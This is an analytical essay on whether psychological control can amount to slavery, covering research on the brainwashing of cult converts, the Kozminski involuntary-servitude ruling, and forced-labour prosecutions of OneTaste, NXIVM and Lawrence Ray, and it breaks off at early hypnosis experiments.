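Delgado increases the danger when he recommends judging contented members' lives by the standards of outsiders and former members, because a "happy slave" is a poor witness. Outsiders can also be unreliable. Barker reports that in January 1979 a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC for their opinions of a list of religious movements that included an invented cult. More than a quarter expressed an unfavourable attitude to the invented cult, and almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families.

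### From prison camps to workshops

The theory of brainwashing came from research on prisoners. In 1961 Robert Lifton published a study of thought reform in communist China, which he described as a process designed to make people replace their beliefs with the indoctrinator's. In the same year Edgar Schein published *Coercive Persuasion*, his term for what had happened to prisoners in the Korean War. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* describes how critics of the new religions applied these ideas to those groups, claiming that they had adopted techniques first used in communist countries.

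Robbins objects that Lifton's and Schein's subjects could not leave. Two other scholars he cites thought true brainwashing needs "prison walls and prison guards to prevent escape". Delgado alleged that some cult camps had locked gates or barbed wire, but where that is true, the leaders are guilty of ordinary false imprisonment and can be convicted without a theory of mind control.

A 1979 study of the Unification Church by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter and colleagues, which Robbins quotes, found little sign of confinement. The researchers asked members what was the strongest action anyone had taken to discourage them from leaving. About 97 per cent reported nothing worse than disapproval or a little argument, and 1 per cent said other members had restricted their movements for less than an hour. But these members had all stayed, and many had probably never tried to leave. Someone under covert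 control might also well describe serious pressure as a little argument.

Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, explains how she avoided relying on members' opinions alone. The church gave her a full list of its British members, from which she chose people at random for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. She gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also tracked over 1,000 people who signed up for residential workshops in or near London during 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

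So of every 1,000 people who attended, about 100 joined and fewer than 50 stayed for at least two years. Galanter got similar results with 104 potential recruits in the United States.

Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects were reversible. She doubted that either total control or completely free choice could explain why converts joined. The movement still won over one visitor in ten, which is remarkable given that it asked people to give up their careers.

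### The people who stayed

Delgado wrote that few cult members "leave voluntarily". Barker's figures show that this was false for the Unification Church in Britain, but they don't show that the members who remained were free. Similarly, Frederick Douglass's escape from Maryland didn't mean that the people still enslaved there were free to leave.

We cannot tell from the numbers of joiners and leavers which of two very different kinds of church produced them. One might offer a demanding religion that appeals to one visitor in ten, most of whom tire of it. The other might use methods that fail on nearly everyone but give its leaders complete power over the few on whom they work.

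The people who left are still some evidence about those who stayed, because they had been members under the same leaders and rules. If most of them could change their minds and go, many of those who stayed probably could have too. This is less convincing for someone who has been a member for ten years, has given away everything she owned and knows nobody outside.

Barker's later research found that a large majority of the first group of children born to Unification Church members have left the movement. Real parents and teachers who try to bring up contented believers are evidently much less successful than the planners in Skinner's Walden Two, whose children "all" get over the barriers.

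The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) defended the idea of brainwashing by treating it as a way of keeping converts, not recruiting them, so the 90 per cent who never joined are irrelevant to his theory. He drew on his own observations of religious groups, where he found resemblances to what Lifton and Schein had seen in prisons. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he presented what members believe they would lose by leaving as a barrier to free religious choice. A member might believe, for instance, that she would lose her soul and everyone she loves.

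Zablocki denies that brainwashing destroys free will, and says that nobody could test a claim that it does. This makes his theory more plausible than Delgado's picture of members who have no wish to escape, but also less relevant to willing slavery. A woman who stays because she dreads what will happen if she leaves is more like Dora Jones than the hypnotist's servant.

The academic dispute has partly been between professions. Barker says the scholars who saw converts as helpless victims were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists tended to reject the idea, with exceptions on both sides. According to an essay published by CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, most scholars who have researched the question think their results contradict the mind-control thesis.

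The two camps had also listened to different people. Barker found that supporters of the brainwashing theory seldom studied current members and relied heavily on former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had removed by force. Members removed this way condemned their old groups much more harshly than those who had left by themselves. *Twist how beliefs may come and go* (2026), from the British security research centre CREST, likewise argues that how someone leaves a group affects how they later explain their membership.

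People who needed outside help to leave may have given harsher accounts because they had been under greater control, rather than because deprogrammers taught them to. Langone (2005) reports surveying about 300 former members of 101 groups. Some 60 per cent had left without outside intervention, and only 13 per cent had been deprogrammed. His respondents were not a random sample, however, and no survey of former members can include those who never got out.

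### Rescue by force

Deprogrammers held adult converts, often after kidnapping them, until they renounced their faith. Barker says parents sometimes paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds for this. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, an English anti-cult group, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist he had tried to deprogram. Many converts went back to their movements more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

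Some American parents first asked a court for a temporary conservatorship, which gives one adult legal control over another. Robbins notes that judges often granted these after hearing only one side. In a 1977 California case about members of the Unification Church, the parents' own psychologist conceded that the converts' symptoms did not match any category in the standard diagnostic manual.

Delgado supported conservatorships for people whose psychological freedom a cult had demonstrably impaired, but he did not recommend private kidnapping. He admitted in a footnote that opponents of deprogramming could turn his argument against it. They could point out that a locked room, constant argument and a demand for recantation are closer to Lifton's prisons than a weekend workshop is. And if a member's praise for his church proves nothing, a former member's gratitude to the people who locked him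 up proves nothing either. Deprogrammers are not slaveholders, since they do not live off the convert's work and they let him go afterwards, but they can still be accused of kidnapping.

Delgado preferred milder remedies where they would work. He suggested requiring recruiters to say which group they represent, as the Federal Trade Commission had required of one company's door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers, and requiring recruits to spend some time away from the group before committing themselves. Both measures address his point about knowledge and capacity by giving people the facts while they can still use them. They would also burden an honest church very little. His proposal to let only licensed professionals use thought-reform techniques is harder to defend, since it would require a legal definition that covered a cult's chanting and all-night lectures but not a monastery's.

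His most ingenious proposal is a document that people could sign in advance, naming groups they do not want to join and asking to be rescued if they are ever found in one. It resembles a living will, in which patients refuse certain treatments before they are too ill to speak. A court would then have evidence of what the person wanted before anyone tried to manipulate them. The case of the hypnotist's servant lacks this evidence. But people also change their religion for reasons of their own. A woman who signed at nineteen and sincerely converted at thirty would have to ask a judge to cancel the document, and the judge would have to decide whether she was still the person who had signed it or whether the church had turned her into someone else.

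## The Kozminski farm: servitude by psychological pressure

The rule that involuntary servitude requires physical or legal force came from *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a dairy farm. Prosecutors accused a Michigan family of holding two men with intellectual disabilities in servitude there. The prosecutors called the men "psychological hostages" and said the family had brainwashed them. A Hare Krishna organisation filed a brief against the prosecutors, arguing that a broad ruling would endanger religious groups. Delgado had hoped for a broad ruling because it could be applied to such groups.

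### Fulmer and Molitoris

Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris were in their sixties, had IQs of 67 and 60, and responded to authority much as a child of eight to ten would. Margarethe Kozminski picked Fulmer up in 1967 while he was walking along a road, and left a note telling his employer, a farmer, that he had gone. A few years later her husband, Ike, brought in Molitoris, who had been living on the streets of Ann Arbor. Neither man had a day off, and their working day often lasted 17 hours. The Kozminskis paid them $15 a week to begin with and eventually stopped paying them at all.

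The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* describes a good deal of violence in the case. Witnesses said that Ike punched Molitoris and cut him over the eye, and that Margarethe dragged him off a tractor, threw him in a ditch and kicked him. The Kozminskis told their herdsmen to hit the men if necessary, and one herdsman beat Molitoris nearly every day. When the men ran away, the family or its employees brought them back. The Kozminskis also threatened to return the men to institutions.

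The family also used pressure that did not depend on force. Ike told Fulmer that his brother and sister did not care about him, and Margarethe told the sister that a visit would upset him. Margarethe ripped a telephone from the wall after Fulmer used it to call a neighbour. The family falsely told visitors that it had custody of the men. It refused to let Fulmer go to a hospital when he cut off the tip of his thumb.

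Jurors heard some evidence in the family's favour, including that Ike delivered groceries every week and that the family took the men to restaurants and baseball games. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, *United States v. Ike Kozminski, et al* (1988), the family's lawyer said that the men had met police officers in town and never complained, and that he thought they had chosen to stay. But Molitoris had wept and asked a man living on the farm to take him away, and Fulmer had told a neighbour that the Kozminskis were killing him. In August 1983 a new herdsman reported the family while they were out of town. When the sheriff arrived, both men asked to leave before the Kozminskis got back.

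These pleas are also a reason to doubt that "brainwashed" was the right word. The Kozminskis may have convinced the men that they had nowhere else to go, but they never made them want to serve. An expert witness testified that the family's treatment caused an "involuntary conversion" to complete dependency. An appeals court ruled that the jury should not have heard this testimony because it did not rest on a generally accepted theory, and the government did not contest the ruling.

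Fulmer and Molitoris did not work freely, and were not free persons while the family decided whom they could talk to and whether they could see a doctor. A court using the 1926 definition could probably have found that they were slaves too, since the Kozminskis used their labour and controlled their movements for more than ten years. But the prosecutors had charged the family with involuntary servitude, and American judges disagreed about what that term meant.

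### Knowing that one could leave

The trial judge told the jury to decide whether the family had used enough pressure, of any kind, to make people in the men's position believe they had no choice but to stay. The jury convicted Ike and Margarethe of holding the men in involuntary servitude, and convicted them and their son John of conspiring to do so. The judge suspended their prison sentences, fined Ike $20,000 and ordered him to pay each man $6,190.80, which for Fulmer came to less than $400 for each year on the farm.

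Appeals courts in other parts of the country had given conflicting answers to the judge's question. In 1961 David Shackney, a rabbi who ran a chicken farm in Connecticut, brought over Luis Oros, a Mexico City taxi driver, with his wife and five children. The contract required work every day for two years, and Shackney had warned Oros that he would have him deported if Oros broke it. Oros had also signed $1,800 worth of promissory notes for travel and visas, and Shackney tore up two $100 notes a month instead of paying the family in cash. But a truck stood near their hut with the keys in the ignition, the Shackneys were often out, and a main road was less than half a mile away.

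A jury convicted Shackney, but Friendly (1964) overturned the verdict in *United States v. Shackney*. He held that the master must leave the servant with "no way to avoid continued service or confinement", or at least make him think so. A servant who knows he can choose freedom is not held in servitude, even if he expects the consequences to be "exceedingly bad". A threat of prison meets this test because the servant will be confined whether he stays or goes. A threat of deportation normally doesn't. Oros, for example, would have been free in Mexico. Friendly wanted a firm line partly because the government had accepted a much broader one. It agreed that an employer would be guilty if he kept a worker by threatening to keep the worker's son out of Yale.

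Another judge in the case, Dimock, agreed that Shackney should go free but thought the means of control should not matter. He considered servitude involuntary when the master has subjugated the servant's will so completely that the servant cannot make a rational choice. A drug addict, for instance, may fear losing his supply more than he fears a beating.

Twenty years later Reinhardt (1984), in *United States v. Mussry*, built on Dimock's idea. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had brought poor Indonesians to the United States as servants, taken their passports and return tickets, and made them work up to 15 hours a day to pay off their fares. A lower court had dismissed most of the charges because they did not allege the use of force or law. Reinhardt restored them, ruling that an employer is guilty if he deliberately makes someone believe, through "improper or wrongful conduct", that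 there is no alternative to working for him. The conduct must be able to have that effect on a reasonable person with a similar background. By this test, an employer who truthfully tells a poor man that there are no other jobs is not guilty, however trapped the man feels.

The two tests would give different results for many frightened workers, but neither clearly covers the hypnotist's servant, who has turned down every chance to leave. He knows he has the alternative of another job, but he does not want one. Dimock's test might cover him if a planted wish to stay makes him incapable of choosing rationally whether to stay.

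In the Kozminskis' case, the appeals court adopted a third rule. It required either the use or threat of physical force or legal coercion, or fraud against a victim who was a minor, an immigrant or mentally incompetent. The court ordered a new trial, and the government asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

### A father's love

The government argued that a master holds someone in servitude if he leaves the person no tolerable alternative or destroys their power to choose. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, one justice objected that "you don't work for somebody unless you want to work for them". Even a man who works to avoid a beating wants to work, given what will happen otherwise. The justice concluded that courts should ask what alternative the master offered, and suggested that only physical harm should count.

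This is a good description of what happened to Fulmer, but it assumes that masters control people only by making their alternatives worse. The government's lawyer, William Bradford Reynolds, gave a counterexample in which someone hypnotises a man so that he wakes up to live as Fulmer and Molitoris had lived and do whatever work he is asked to do. Reynolds thought this would clearly be involuntary servitude, and Justice Stevens later asked the family's lawyer whether it wasn't about as clear a case as one could find. The lawyer replied that nobody can be hypnotised without wanting to be, so the man would have chosen his condition. Even if that were true of hypnosis, a man who agrees to be hypnotised to help him stop smoking has not agreed to a lifetime of farm work.

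The justices spent more time on the example of a son who loves his father and would find losing his father's love worse than any beating. The father wants him to work in the family business. Reynolds said this could be a question for a jury if the father meant to keep his son there against his will and left him no viable alternative. A justice told Reynolds he was going to destroy a lot of family businesses.

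Justice O'Connor, writing for five of the nine justices, used this answer against the government. If threatening to withdraw affection could be a crime, she reasoned, then a politician who used charisma to attract unpaid helpers could also be a criminal, as could a preacher who used religious teaching to get his followers to work for him. Prosecutors and juries would have to decide which kinds of influence were bad enough to punish, and might decide unfairly. Guilt would also depend entirely on the victim's state of mind, so people would have no fair warning of what the law forbade. She therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about what a criminal law covers in the defendant's favour.

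The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* had already answered some of this by pointing out that courts judge a victim's state of mind in any crime that depends on lack of consent, such as rape. It adds that people who work out of affection, loyalty or devotion do so by their own choice, so the law would not apply to them. That is true of most people who work for love, but it does not help a jury recognise someone whose devotion results from control.

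Reinhardt had given a better answer, that a person who sets out to coerce someone by wrongful means can hardly complain that he had no warning. O'Connor replied that an intention to hold someone in servitude gives no warning if nobody can say what servitude is. Her reply is convincing for the father, who may not know when his asking has become coercion. It is much less convincing for the hypnotist, who plants wishes in secret because he knows that his servant would object. A legislature could give him fair warning by making it a crime to obtain someone's labour by hypnosis or drugs. But a law that lists methods will miss those nobody has thought of yet, and a law broad enough to include them may include the father again.

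### The padrone law

O'Connor also argued from history. In every case in which the Supreme Court had found involuntary servitude, the victim had to work or face legal punishment. Congress wrote the modern statute in 1948 by combining two older ones, a ban on the slave trade and the Padrone statute of 1874. Padrones were men who took young boys from their families in Italy and put them to work in American cities as beggars and street musicians. The 1874 law punished anyone who brought into the United States a person "inveigled or forcibly kidnapped" abroad, in order to hold them in involuntary service. "Inveigled" means won over by coaxing or trickery.

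This suggests Congress knew a master could get servants without force. O'Connor replied that the word applied only to how the boys came to America, not to how the padrones kept them there. Once there, they were stranded in hostile cities without family or schooling, and had to work or risk physical harm. Justice Brennan, who disagreed with her definition, thought these pressures were psychological, social and economic, and that calling them physical was "at best strained".

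Brennan seems right about this. O'Connor even allowed that a child might be under physical coercion if someone told him he could go home, but only late at night, through a strange area. If that counts as physical coercion, her line is much less clear than she needed it to be. But the boys' case supports the idea of willing servitude no more than Fulmer's does. As Brennan described them, they submitted because they had nobody else to turn to.

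### A slavelike condition

Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, pointed out that the ban on involuntary servitude does not specify any particular means of coercion. A threat to kill a person's children may be harder to resist than a threat to beat the person. Brennan also listed hypnosis, blackmail, fraud, deceit and isolation as ways to subjugate a servant's will.

Brennan nevertheless rejected the government's test. A preacher might tell his followers that they will rot in hell unless they work for the church, and a believer would find that threat worse than a beating. He also admitted that it is very hard to distinguish a person who has lost "the capacity for rational calculation" from one moved by love, charisma, a persuasive argument or religious fervour, and he thought a criminal law could not depend on that distinction.

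Brennan proposed looking at how the victim lived. If a master used or threatened force or legal action, compelling any service would be a crime. If he used other means, he would be guilty only if he actually reduced the victim to a condition like that of slaves before the Civil War. The signs of this condition were complete domination of the victim's life, oppressive work and living conditions, and a lack of pay or personal freedom. If someone felt compelled to live like that, a jury could reasonably conclude that he had been unable to think rationally. In a case about religious indoctrination, prosecutors would also have to show that the leader intended to coerce people into such a life, and was not simply spreading sincere beliefs.

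Brennan's test would work well for Fulmer and Molitoris. A justice had made a similar point at the hearing, that terrible conditions tend to prove that threats were made, because few people would otherwise put up with them. But some people choose hardship, like the religious followers the family's lawyer mentioned, who wear hair shirts and go barefoot. It is also possible for someone under complete control to live in comfort.

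The hypnotist dominates his servant's whole life and takes his savings, but the servant is well housed and does not feel compelled to do anything. A jury might still convict the hypnotist under Brennan's test, since Brennan did not make any single sign decisive. If the hypnotist learned of the test, he could make conviction less likely by paying a modest wage and giving the servant Sundays off. Brennan valued money, free time and contact with other people because they help a worker leave a bad employer, but they would not help a servant whose employer had removed his wish to leave.

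O'Connor replied that Brennan's test would be useful only if he accepted that physical or legal coercion was necessary to slavery before the Civil War. Otherwise, juries would have to decide for themselves which conditions were intolerable, and she thought this was a value judgment for Congress. She had a point about the history, because the law provided for the return of any slave who ran away, including the contented slave of a kind master. But masters may have needed the law only because they had no other reliable way to keep people. If so, someone who found another way might still have made a person a slave.

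Stevens, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the courts did not need a general definition. He would have let juries consider all the circumstances, and he doubted that any prosecutor would charge the loving father. He believed the Kozminskis had been fairly convicted but accepted that the ruling on the expert witness required a new trial.

### What the Court left open

All nine justices agreed to send the case back. The majority thought a jury could convict the Kozminskis on the evidence of force and threats alone, so it did not acquit them. Prosecutors could still use evidence of other pressures. A victim's disabilities could help show that a threat was believable, and isolation or hunger could support disputed testimony about violence.

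O'Connor suggested that threatening to institutionalize a person like Molitoris, or to deport an immigrant, might count as legal coercion. This was more generous to workers than Friendly had been to Oros. Annenberg Classroom's *Deportation Threat If Immigrant Refuses To Work Is Unconstitutional* describes *United States v. Veerapol*, in which another appeals court upheld a restaurant owner's conviction in 2002. The owner had brought a woman from Thailand, isolated her, and threatened her with deportation and other legal action when she thought of leaving.

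The U.S. Supreme Court limited its definition to prosecutions under two criminal statutes, one against holding people in involuntary servitude and the other against conspiring to violate constitutional rights. Because the second protects only rights that are already well defined, O'Connor looked at what earlier decisions had established about the Thirteenth Amendment, and wrote that the Court drew "no conclusions" about the amendment's potential scope. Brennan noted that involuntary servitude might have a wider meaning outside criminal law, for example when courts decide what rights the amendment gives people or what laws Congress may pass to enforce it. The majority also said that its definition would hold only until Congress changed the law. Congress later did so by passing a broader statute on forced labour.

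The justices therefore left open whether psychological control can enslave someone, and whether someone who serves gladly could be a slave. The amendment bans "slavery" as well as "involuntary servitude", and only the second phrase requires the service to be involuntary. An 1867 law that Friendly quotes comes closer to addressing willing service. It abolished peonage, or forced work to pay off a debt, and cancelled all state and territorial laws that upheld the "voluntary or involuntary service" of peons. Congress included voluntary service because people usually became peons by signing a contract, and the law then held them to it when they wanted to leave. The hypnotist's servant never wants to leave, so a prosecutor would probably do better to charge the hypnotist with slavery than with involuntary servitude.

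## OneTaste: forced labour through dependence and debt

Congress answered the Kozminski ruling in 2000 by creating the crime of forced labour. The Justice Department's *Involuntary Servitude, Forced Labor, And Sex Trafficking Statutes Enforced* says the new law covers more kinds of coercion. In 2025 a Brooklyn jury convicted two leaders of OneTaste, a company that sold courses in sexual wellness, of conspiring to commit forced labour. The alleged pressure was largely psychological and financial, and some of the women who testified had praised the company while they worked for it. Those women seem closer than Fulmer and Molitoris to people who serve willingly.

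### What counts as serious harm

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1589* (2024), it is a crime to obtain someone's labour knowingly by any of four means:

1. force, physical restraint, or threats of either;
2. "serious harm or threats of serious harm" to the worker or another person;
3. abuse of the law or legal process, or threats of it;
4. a "scheme, plan, or pattern" intended to make the worker believe that she or someone else will suffer serious harm or physical restraint if she does not work.

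The original law did not define serious harm, but in 2008 Congress defined it as any harm, "whether physical or nonphysical, including psychological, financial, or reputational harm", that is serious enough to make "a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances" work to avoid it. An employer who threatens to send a housekeeper's private photographs to her parents could therefore be guilty without touching her. The harm need not be real. It would be enough to trick a farmhand into believing that a gang will burn down his mother's house if he quits.

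Justice O'Connor had worried that if psychological pressure counted, guilt would depend entirely on the victim's state of mind and nobody would have fair warning of what the law forbids. The reasonable-person test, which resembles the one Reinhardt had proposed in *Mussry*, partly answers this worry. Suppose a waitress works unpaid on Sundays because she cannot bear to disappoint her manager. She may dread his disappointment more than a beating, but few reasonable waitresses would work for nothing to avoid it, so he has not committed forced labour. The test still allows for a victim's weaknesses. For example, a threat of deportation that would mean nothing to a citizen might compel a recent immigrant who speaks no English.

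O'Connor also worried that juries would have to make value judgments that belong to Congress. The test does not remove that worry, because a jury must still decide how much loneliness or shame a reasonable person would work to avoid. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Mohamed Toure*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the definition is not unconstitutionally vague. But the conduct in that case clearly fell within the definition. The defendants had brought a girl of nine or ten from Guinea, made her work unpaid for 16 years, and often beaten her.

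### Debt, surveillance and past trauma

Nicole Daedone co-founded OneTaste in San Francisco in 2004, and Rachel Cherwitz became its head of sales. The company taught "orgasmic meditation", a 15-minute practice in which a partner strokes a woman's genitals. About 35,000 people took its courses.

*OneTaste Founder and Former Head of Sales Indicted for Forced Labor Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2023) alleges that the two women sought out people who had suffered trauma and promised to heal it with courses that cost up to tens of thousands of dollars. Prosecutors said the women encouraged members who could not pay to borrow, and sometimes helped them open credit cards. They also said the women kept members under constant surveillance in communal homes, gathered intimate information about them, broke up their relationships and told them to move at short notice.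 Michigan Public's *Leaders of 'orgasmic meditation' company were convicted of forced labor* (2025) adds that members slept in shared, assigned beds.

These methods reinforce one another. A member who left would still owe the credit card company and might lose her home, her work and most of her friends on the same day. If she had told the leaders about her worst experiences, they would also know how best to persuade her to stay.

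In *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), prosecutors said that members worked long hours, often seven days a week, for little or no pay, and got too little sleep. Three witnesses said the defendants, Daedone and Cherwitz, had coerced them into becoming "handlers" for the company's first investor, who was Daedone's boyfriend. They had to live with him, do his housework and perform sex acts at his direction. Others testified that the defendants used threats to make them perform sex acts with potential clients and investors. The women faced dismissal, demotion, ostracism, and financial and "spiritual" ruin.

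The jury convicted both defendants on June 9, 2025, after a five-week trial. On March 30, 2026, Judge Diane Gujarati sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half. She ordered Daedone to forfeit $12 million, which is what Daedone had sold the company for, and awarded about $888,000 to seven victims. Prosecutors had asked for a 20-year sentence for Daedone, while her lawyers had asked for about two years, according to AP's *Founder of ‘orgasmic meditation’ company gets 9 years in prison*.

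Prosecutors had charged only conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. As Reason (2025) points out, the jurors therefore had to decide what the defendants intended, not whether anyone had performed forced labour. One prosecutor told them that whether the victims had suffered serious harm was "absolutely not the question of this trial". The jury's verdict does not establish that the scheme harmed people, though the judge evidently believed it had, since she awarded them money.

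### Adults who could leave

Cherwitz's lawyers made the fullest case for the defence after the verdict, when they asked the judge to sentence her to the time she had already served. Cohen and Lin (2025), in *Sentencing Memorandum*, stress that the women were American citizens with college degrees who knew what OneTaste taught when they joined. They add that some left other jobs to work there knowing the pay would be poor, that nobody threatened the women with violence or deportation, and that the women could leave at any time.

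The women had also written long, enthusiastic posts about OneTaste while they worked there. In ten meetings with the government, one witness had described Cherwitz only as a victim of manipulation herself. The defence argued at trial that the women had stayed because they wanted to, and concluded only later that OneTaste had harmed them. If so, they may have good reason to regret those years, but that would not make their work forced labour.

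The lawyers also denied that Cherwitz had meant to coerce anyone. They said she earned about $35,000 a year on average, believed in the practice, and pushed people because she thought they wanted her to. They argued that she could not have known people felt forced when those people kept saying the opposite.

Cohen and Lin called the prosecution's theory unprecedented. The closest cases they found were civil suits, which the workers had lost even though a civil suit requires less proof than a prosecution. In *Headley v. Church of Scientology*, for example, an appeals court rejected a forced-labour claim in 2012. The workers said they had feared excommunication, which would have cut them off from family and friends, but they had also been able to leave at times.

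The lawyers contrasted Cherwitz with a Wisconsin couple, the Calimlims, who took a Filipina housekeeper's passport and kept her hidden for 19 years. They told her she could go to prison if anyone discovered her. In all that time she answered the door of their second house once, on Halloween. The Calimlims were each sentenced to six years in prison, and Cherwitz was later sentenced to six and a half.

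*When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), an opinion article in the National Law Review, also complains that the judge excluded defence witnesses unless they had been with the government's witnesses "24/7", which nobody could have been. Prosecutors called no expert on brainwashing, so the defence had no chance to challenge the theory as bad science. An appeals court had rejected expert testimony of that kind in the Kozminskis' case, but the article argues that the same idea reached the OneTaste jury through ordinary witnesses and closing speeches.

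The women's consent when they joined proves little, as in *Tang*, the Australian brothel case. Their freedom to walk out is better evidence for the defence, but it is not decisive under this statute, because a worker who can leave only by suffering serious harm may still be a victim of forced labour. All nine women who testified had left voluntarily, as most of Barker's converts did, but that doesn't rule out earlier threats. Their praise at the time is harder to reconcile with forced labour.

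### The appeal and the pardon campaign

Both women have appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Reason's *Beyond orgasm* (2026) quotes a letter in which CAP LC, a European religious-freedom group, told the United Nations Human Rights Council that the convictions rested "solely on psychological influence". In July 2026 The Daily Beast's *Leading Scholars Slam Jailing of Orgasm Guru Using Junk Science* reported that twenty scholars of religious freedom considered the case a dangerous precedent.

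The lawyer Alan Dershowitz has said he will ask President Trump to pardon both women. The journalist Frank Parlato has also campaigned for them, with a "pardon column" that includes *The Prosecution That Turned Belief Into Crime* (2026). Parlato reported in *OneTaste Case Raises Questions Over Forced-Labor Conspiracy Charge* that both were still in federal prison in September 2026. As of early December, it appears that the Second Circuit had not ruled and Trump had not pardoned either woman.

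### Happiness as evidence of coercion

By saying "solely", CAP LC leaves out the threats that witnesses described. If Daedone told a woman that she would lose her job and her friends unless she slept with a client, that was a threat of harm, and the jury could ask whether it would have compelled a reasonable person in her position. But the prosecution also made a broader argument, saying in closing that for the victims "choice wasn't something they were in a psychological state to even consider". One witness said that she had been both happy and brainwashed, and that "the happiness is part of the brainwashing".

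Her explanation may be true, but it does not fit the statute well. If she worked because she was happy, she was not working to avoid harm. Perhaps she was happy with most of her life at OneTaste but afraid of one part of it. A woman might love the classes and her housemates, and so dread what would happen if she refused an investor. The former salesperson whose testimony appears in Law360's *USA v. Cherwitz et al* said that she "lost touch with reality" and felt coerced into unwanted sexual acts. Feeling coerced is what matters under the law, and someone can feel coerced a week after writing a glowing post.

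The jurors gave no reasons, so we cannot know whether they relied on evidence of fear or on the idea of brainwashing. *Founder of Sexual Wellness Company “OneTaste” and Former Head of Sales Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, quotes an FBI official who did not distinguish between the two when he called it a crime to control workers through "lies, manipulation, and abuse". The statute is narrower than that. It does not cover a manager who flatters his staff into working late, because he has manipulated them without making them fear anything.

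Prosecutors asked the jury to count the loss of "your job or your friends or your family or your belief system" as serious harm. A leader can dismiss a member or tell her friends to shun her, but her belief system is different, because it may be what makes her want to serve. A member who works because she thinks she will otherwise be spiritually ruined does fear harm, but so does a volunteer who cleans a church because he is afraid of hell. Brennan's distinction between coercion and sincere preaching helps separate such cases, because a leader who invents a spiritual danger whenever she needs workers is scheming to get their labour. A jury may still find it hard to tell that leader from a sincere preacher.

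The National Law Review article argues that the reasonable-person test becomes circular in such cases because prosecutors claim that the defendants destroyed the victims' capacity for reasonable choice, then ask what a reasonable person in the victims' circumstances would have done. Whether this is circular depends on what "circumstances" includes. If it includes only debts, housing and friendships, the jury can compare the victim with someone who has the same problems but can still choose reasonably. If it also includes every belief the defendants taught her, any sufficiently persuasive teaching could satisfy the test. Employers and preachers can better predict what is illegal under the narrower reading, but it protects a woman with large debts better than one whose beliefs have changed completely.

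### NXIVM and Lawrence Ray

The same federal court had already tried Keith Raniere, who led NXIVM, a self-improvement company based near Albany, New York. He also secretly headed DOS, a women's group within NXIVM whose members called themselves slaves and the women above them "masters". To join, each recruit had to hand over "collateral", such as naked photographs or damaging statements about her family, and she later had to supply more. In 2019 a jury convicted Raniere of several crimes, including forced-labour conspiracy, and the judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

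The forced-labour charge is much easier to understand in Raniere's case than in OneTaste's because the women had given collateral. They had agreed to join, and some continued to defend Raniere after his conviction, but anyone who disobeyed had reason to fear that her photographs would get out. Daedone and Cherwitz also collected intimate information. When prosecutors announced the charges, they said the two used it to make members dependent, which is a less definite threat than blackmail.

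Some DOS members may not have been thinking about the photographs they had given as collateral when they obeyed. Suppose one obeyed for a year out of admiration alone. Her master could still have ruined her, as a kind slaveholder can still whip. But if she would have done the same work without that power over her, it is doubtful that anyone obtained her work "by means of" it. Prosecutors could still charge the people who had agreed to use the collateral.

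Lawrence Ray relied partly on guilt. He moved into his daughter's student housing at Sarah Lawrence College in 2010, and over the following years convinced several of her friends that they had poisoned him or damaged his property. He extracted false confessions, demanded repayment, and had some of them do unpaid work on a family property in North Carolina. A jury convicted him in 2022 of charges including forced labour, and he received a 60-year sentence.

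False guilt can make someone want to serve. A student who believes she poisoned a man may think she owes him her labour and be ashamed to stop. Planted guilt is therefore closer to covert control than blackmail is. But Ray also beat and threatened his victims and used their confessions against them, so the jury did not have to decide whether guilt alone would have been enough.

### The servant who fears nothing

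A contented servant with no fear of leaving seems to fall outside the forced-labour statute. The hypnotist uses no force, makes no threats, and does not intend the servant to believe that anything bad will happen if he stops working. Under the 2008 definition, a harm counts only if it would make a reasonable person work to avoid it. A prosecutor could argue that taking over a man's will is itself a serious psychological harm, and that the hypnotist obtained his labour by means of it, but the servant does not keep house to avoid being hypnotised.

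The same hypnotist would be guilty if he had made the man believe that leaving the house would blind him. He could therefore avoid conviction by making the man feel affection instead of fear, even if affection gave the hypnotist more complete control.

In practice he might not trust the servant's affection to last twenty years. Suppose he and his housekeeper agree that if the servant ever stops wanting to serve, they will keep him working by threatening to kill his sister. The servant works gladly throughout and never hears of the plan. A prosecutor might still be able to convict them both of conspiracy, because the crime consists in the agreement.

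## Hypnosis, magicians and chatbots: how far covert influence reaches

The hypnotist who keeps a contented servant for twenty years is imaginary, as are Plum's neuroscientists and Beth's dean. If nobody can do what he does, it matters less that the forced-labour statute does not cover him. Researchers have tested real ways of influencing people without threats, including hypnosis, magicians' techniques for making a spectator choose a particular card, and conversations with chatbots.

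### Snakes and acid

In 1939 a researcher named Rowland reported that hypnotised people would reach for a live rattlesnake and throw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face. When he asked 42 other people to pick up the snake, all but one were too frightened to go near its box. P. C. Young got similar results in 1952 with seven of eight hypnotised people. Many readers took these studies as evidence that a hypnotist can make people do things they would otherwise refuse.

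But Rowland and Young had put strong pressure on the hypnotised people and much less on the others. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated the tests at the University of Sydney with a better comparison. They chose six students who went into deep hypnosis easily and six who did not respond to it at all, and told the second six to pretend to be hypnotised. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending, so he treated all twelve alike.

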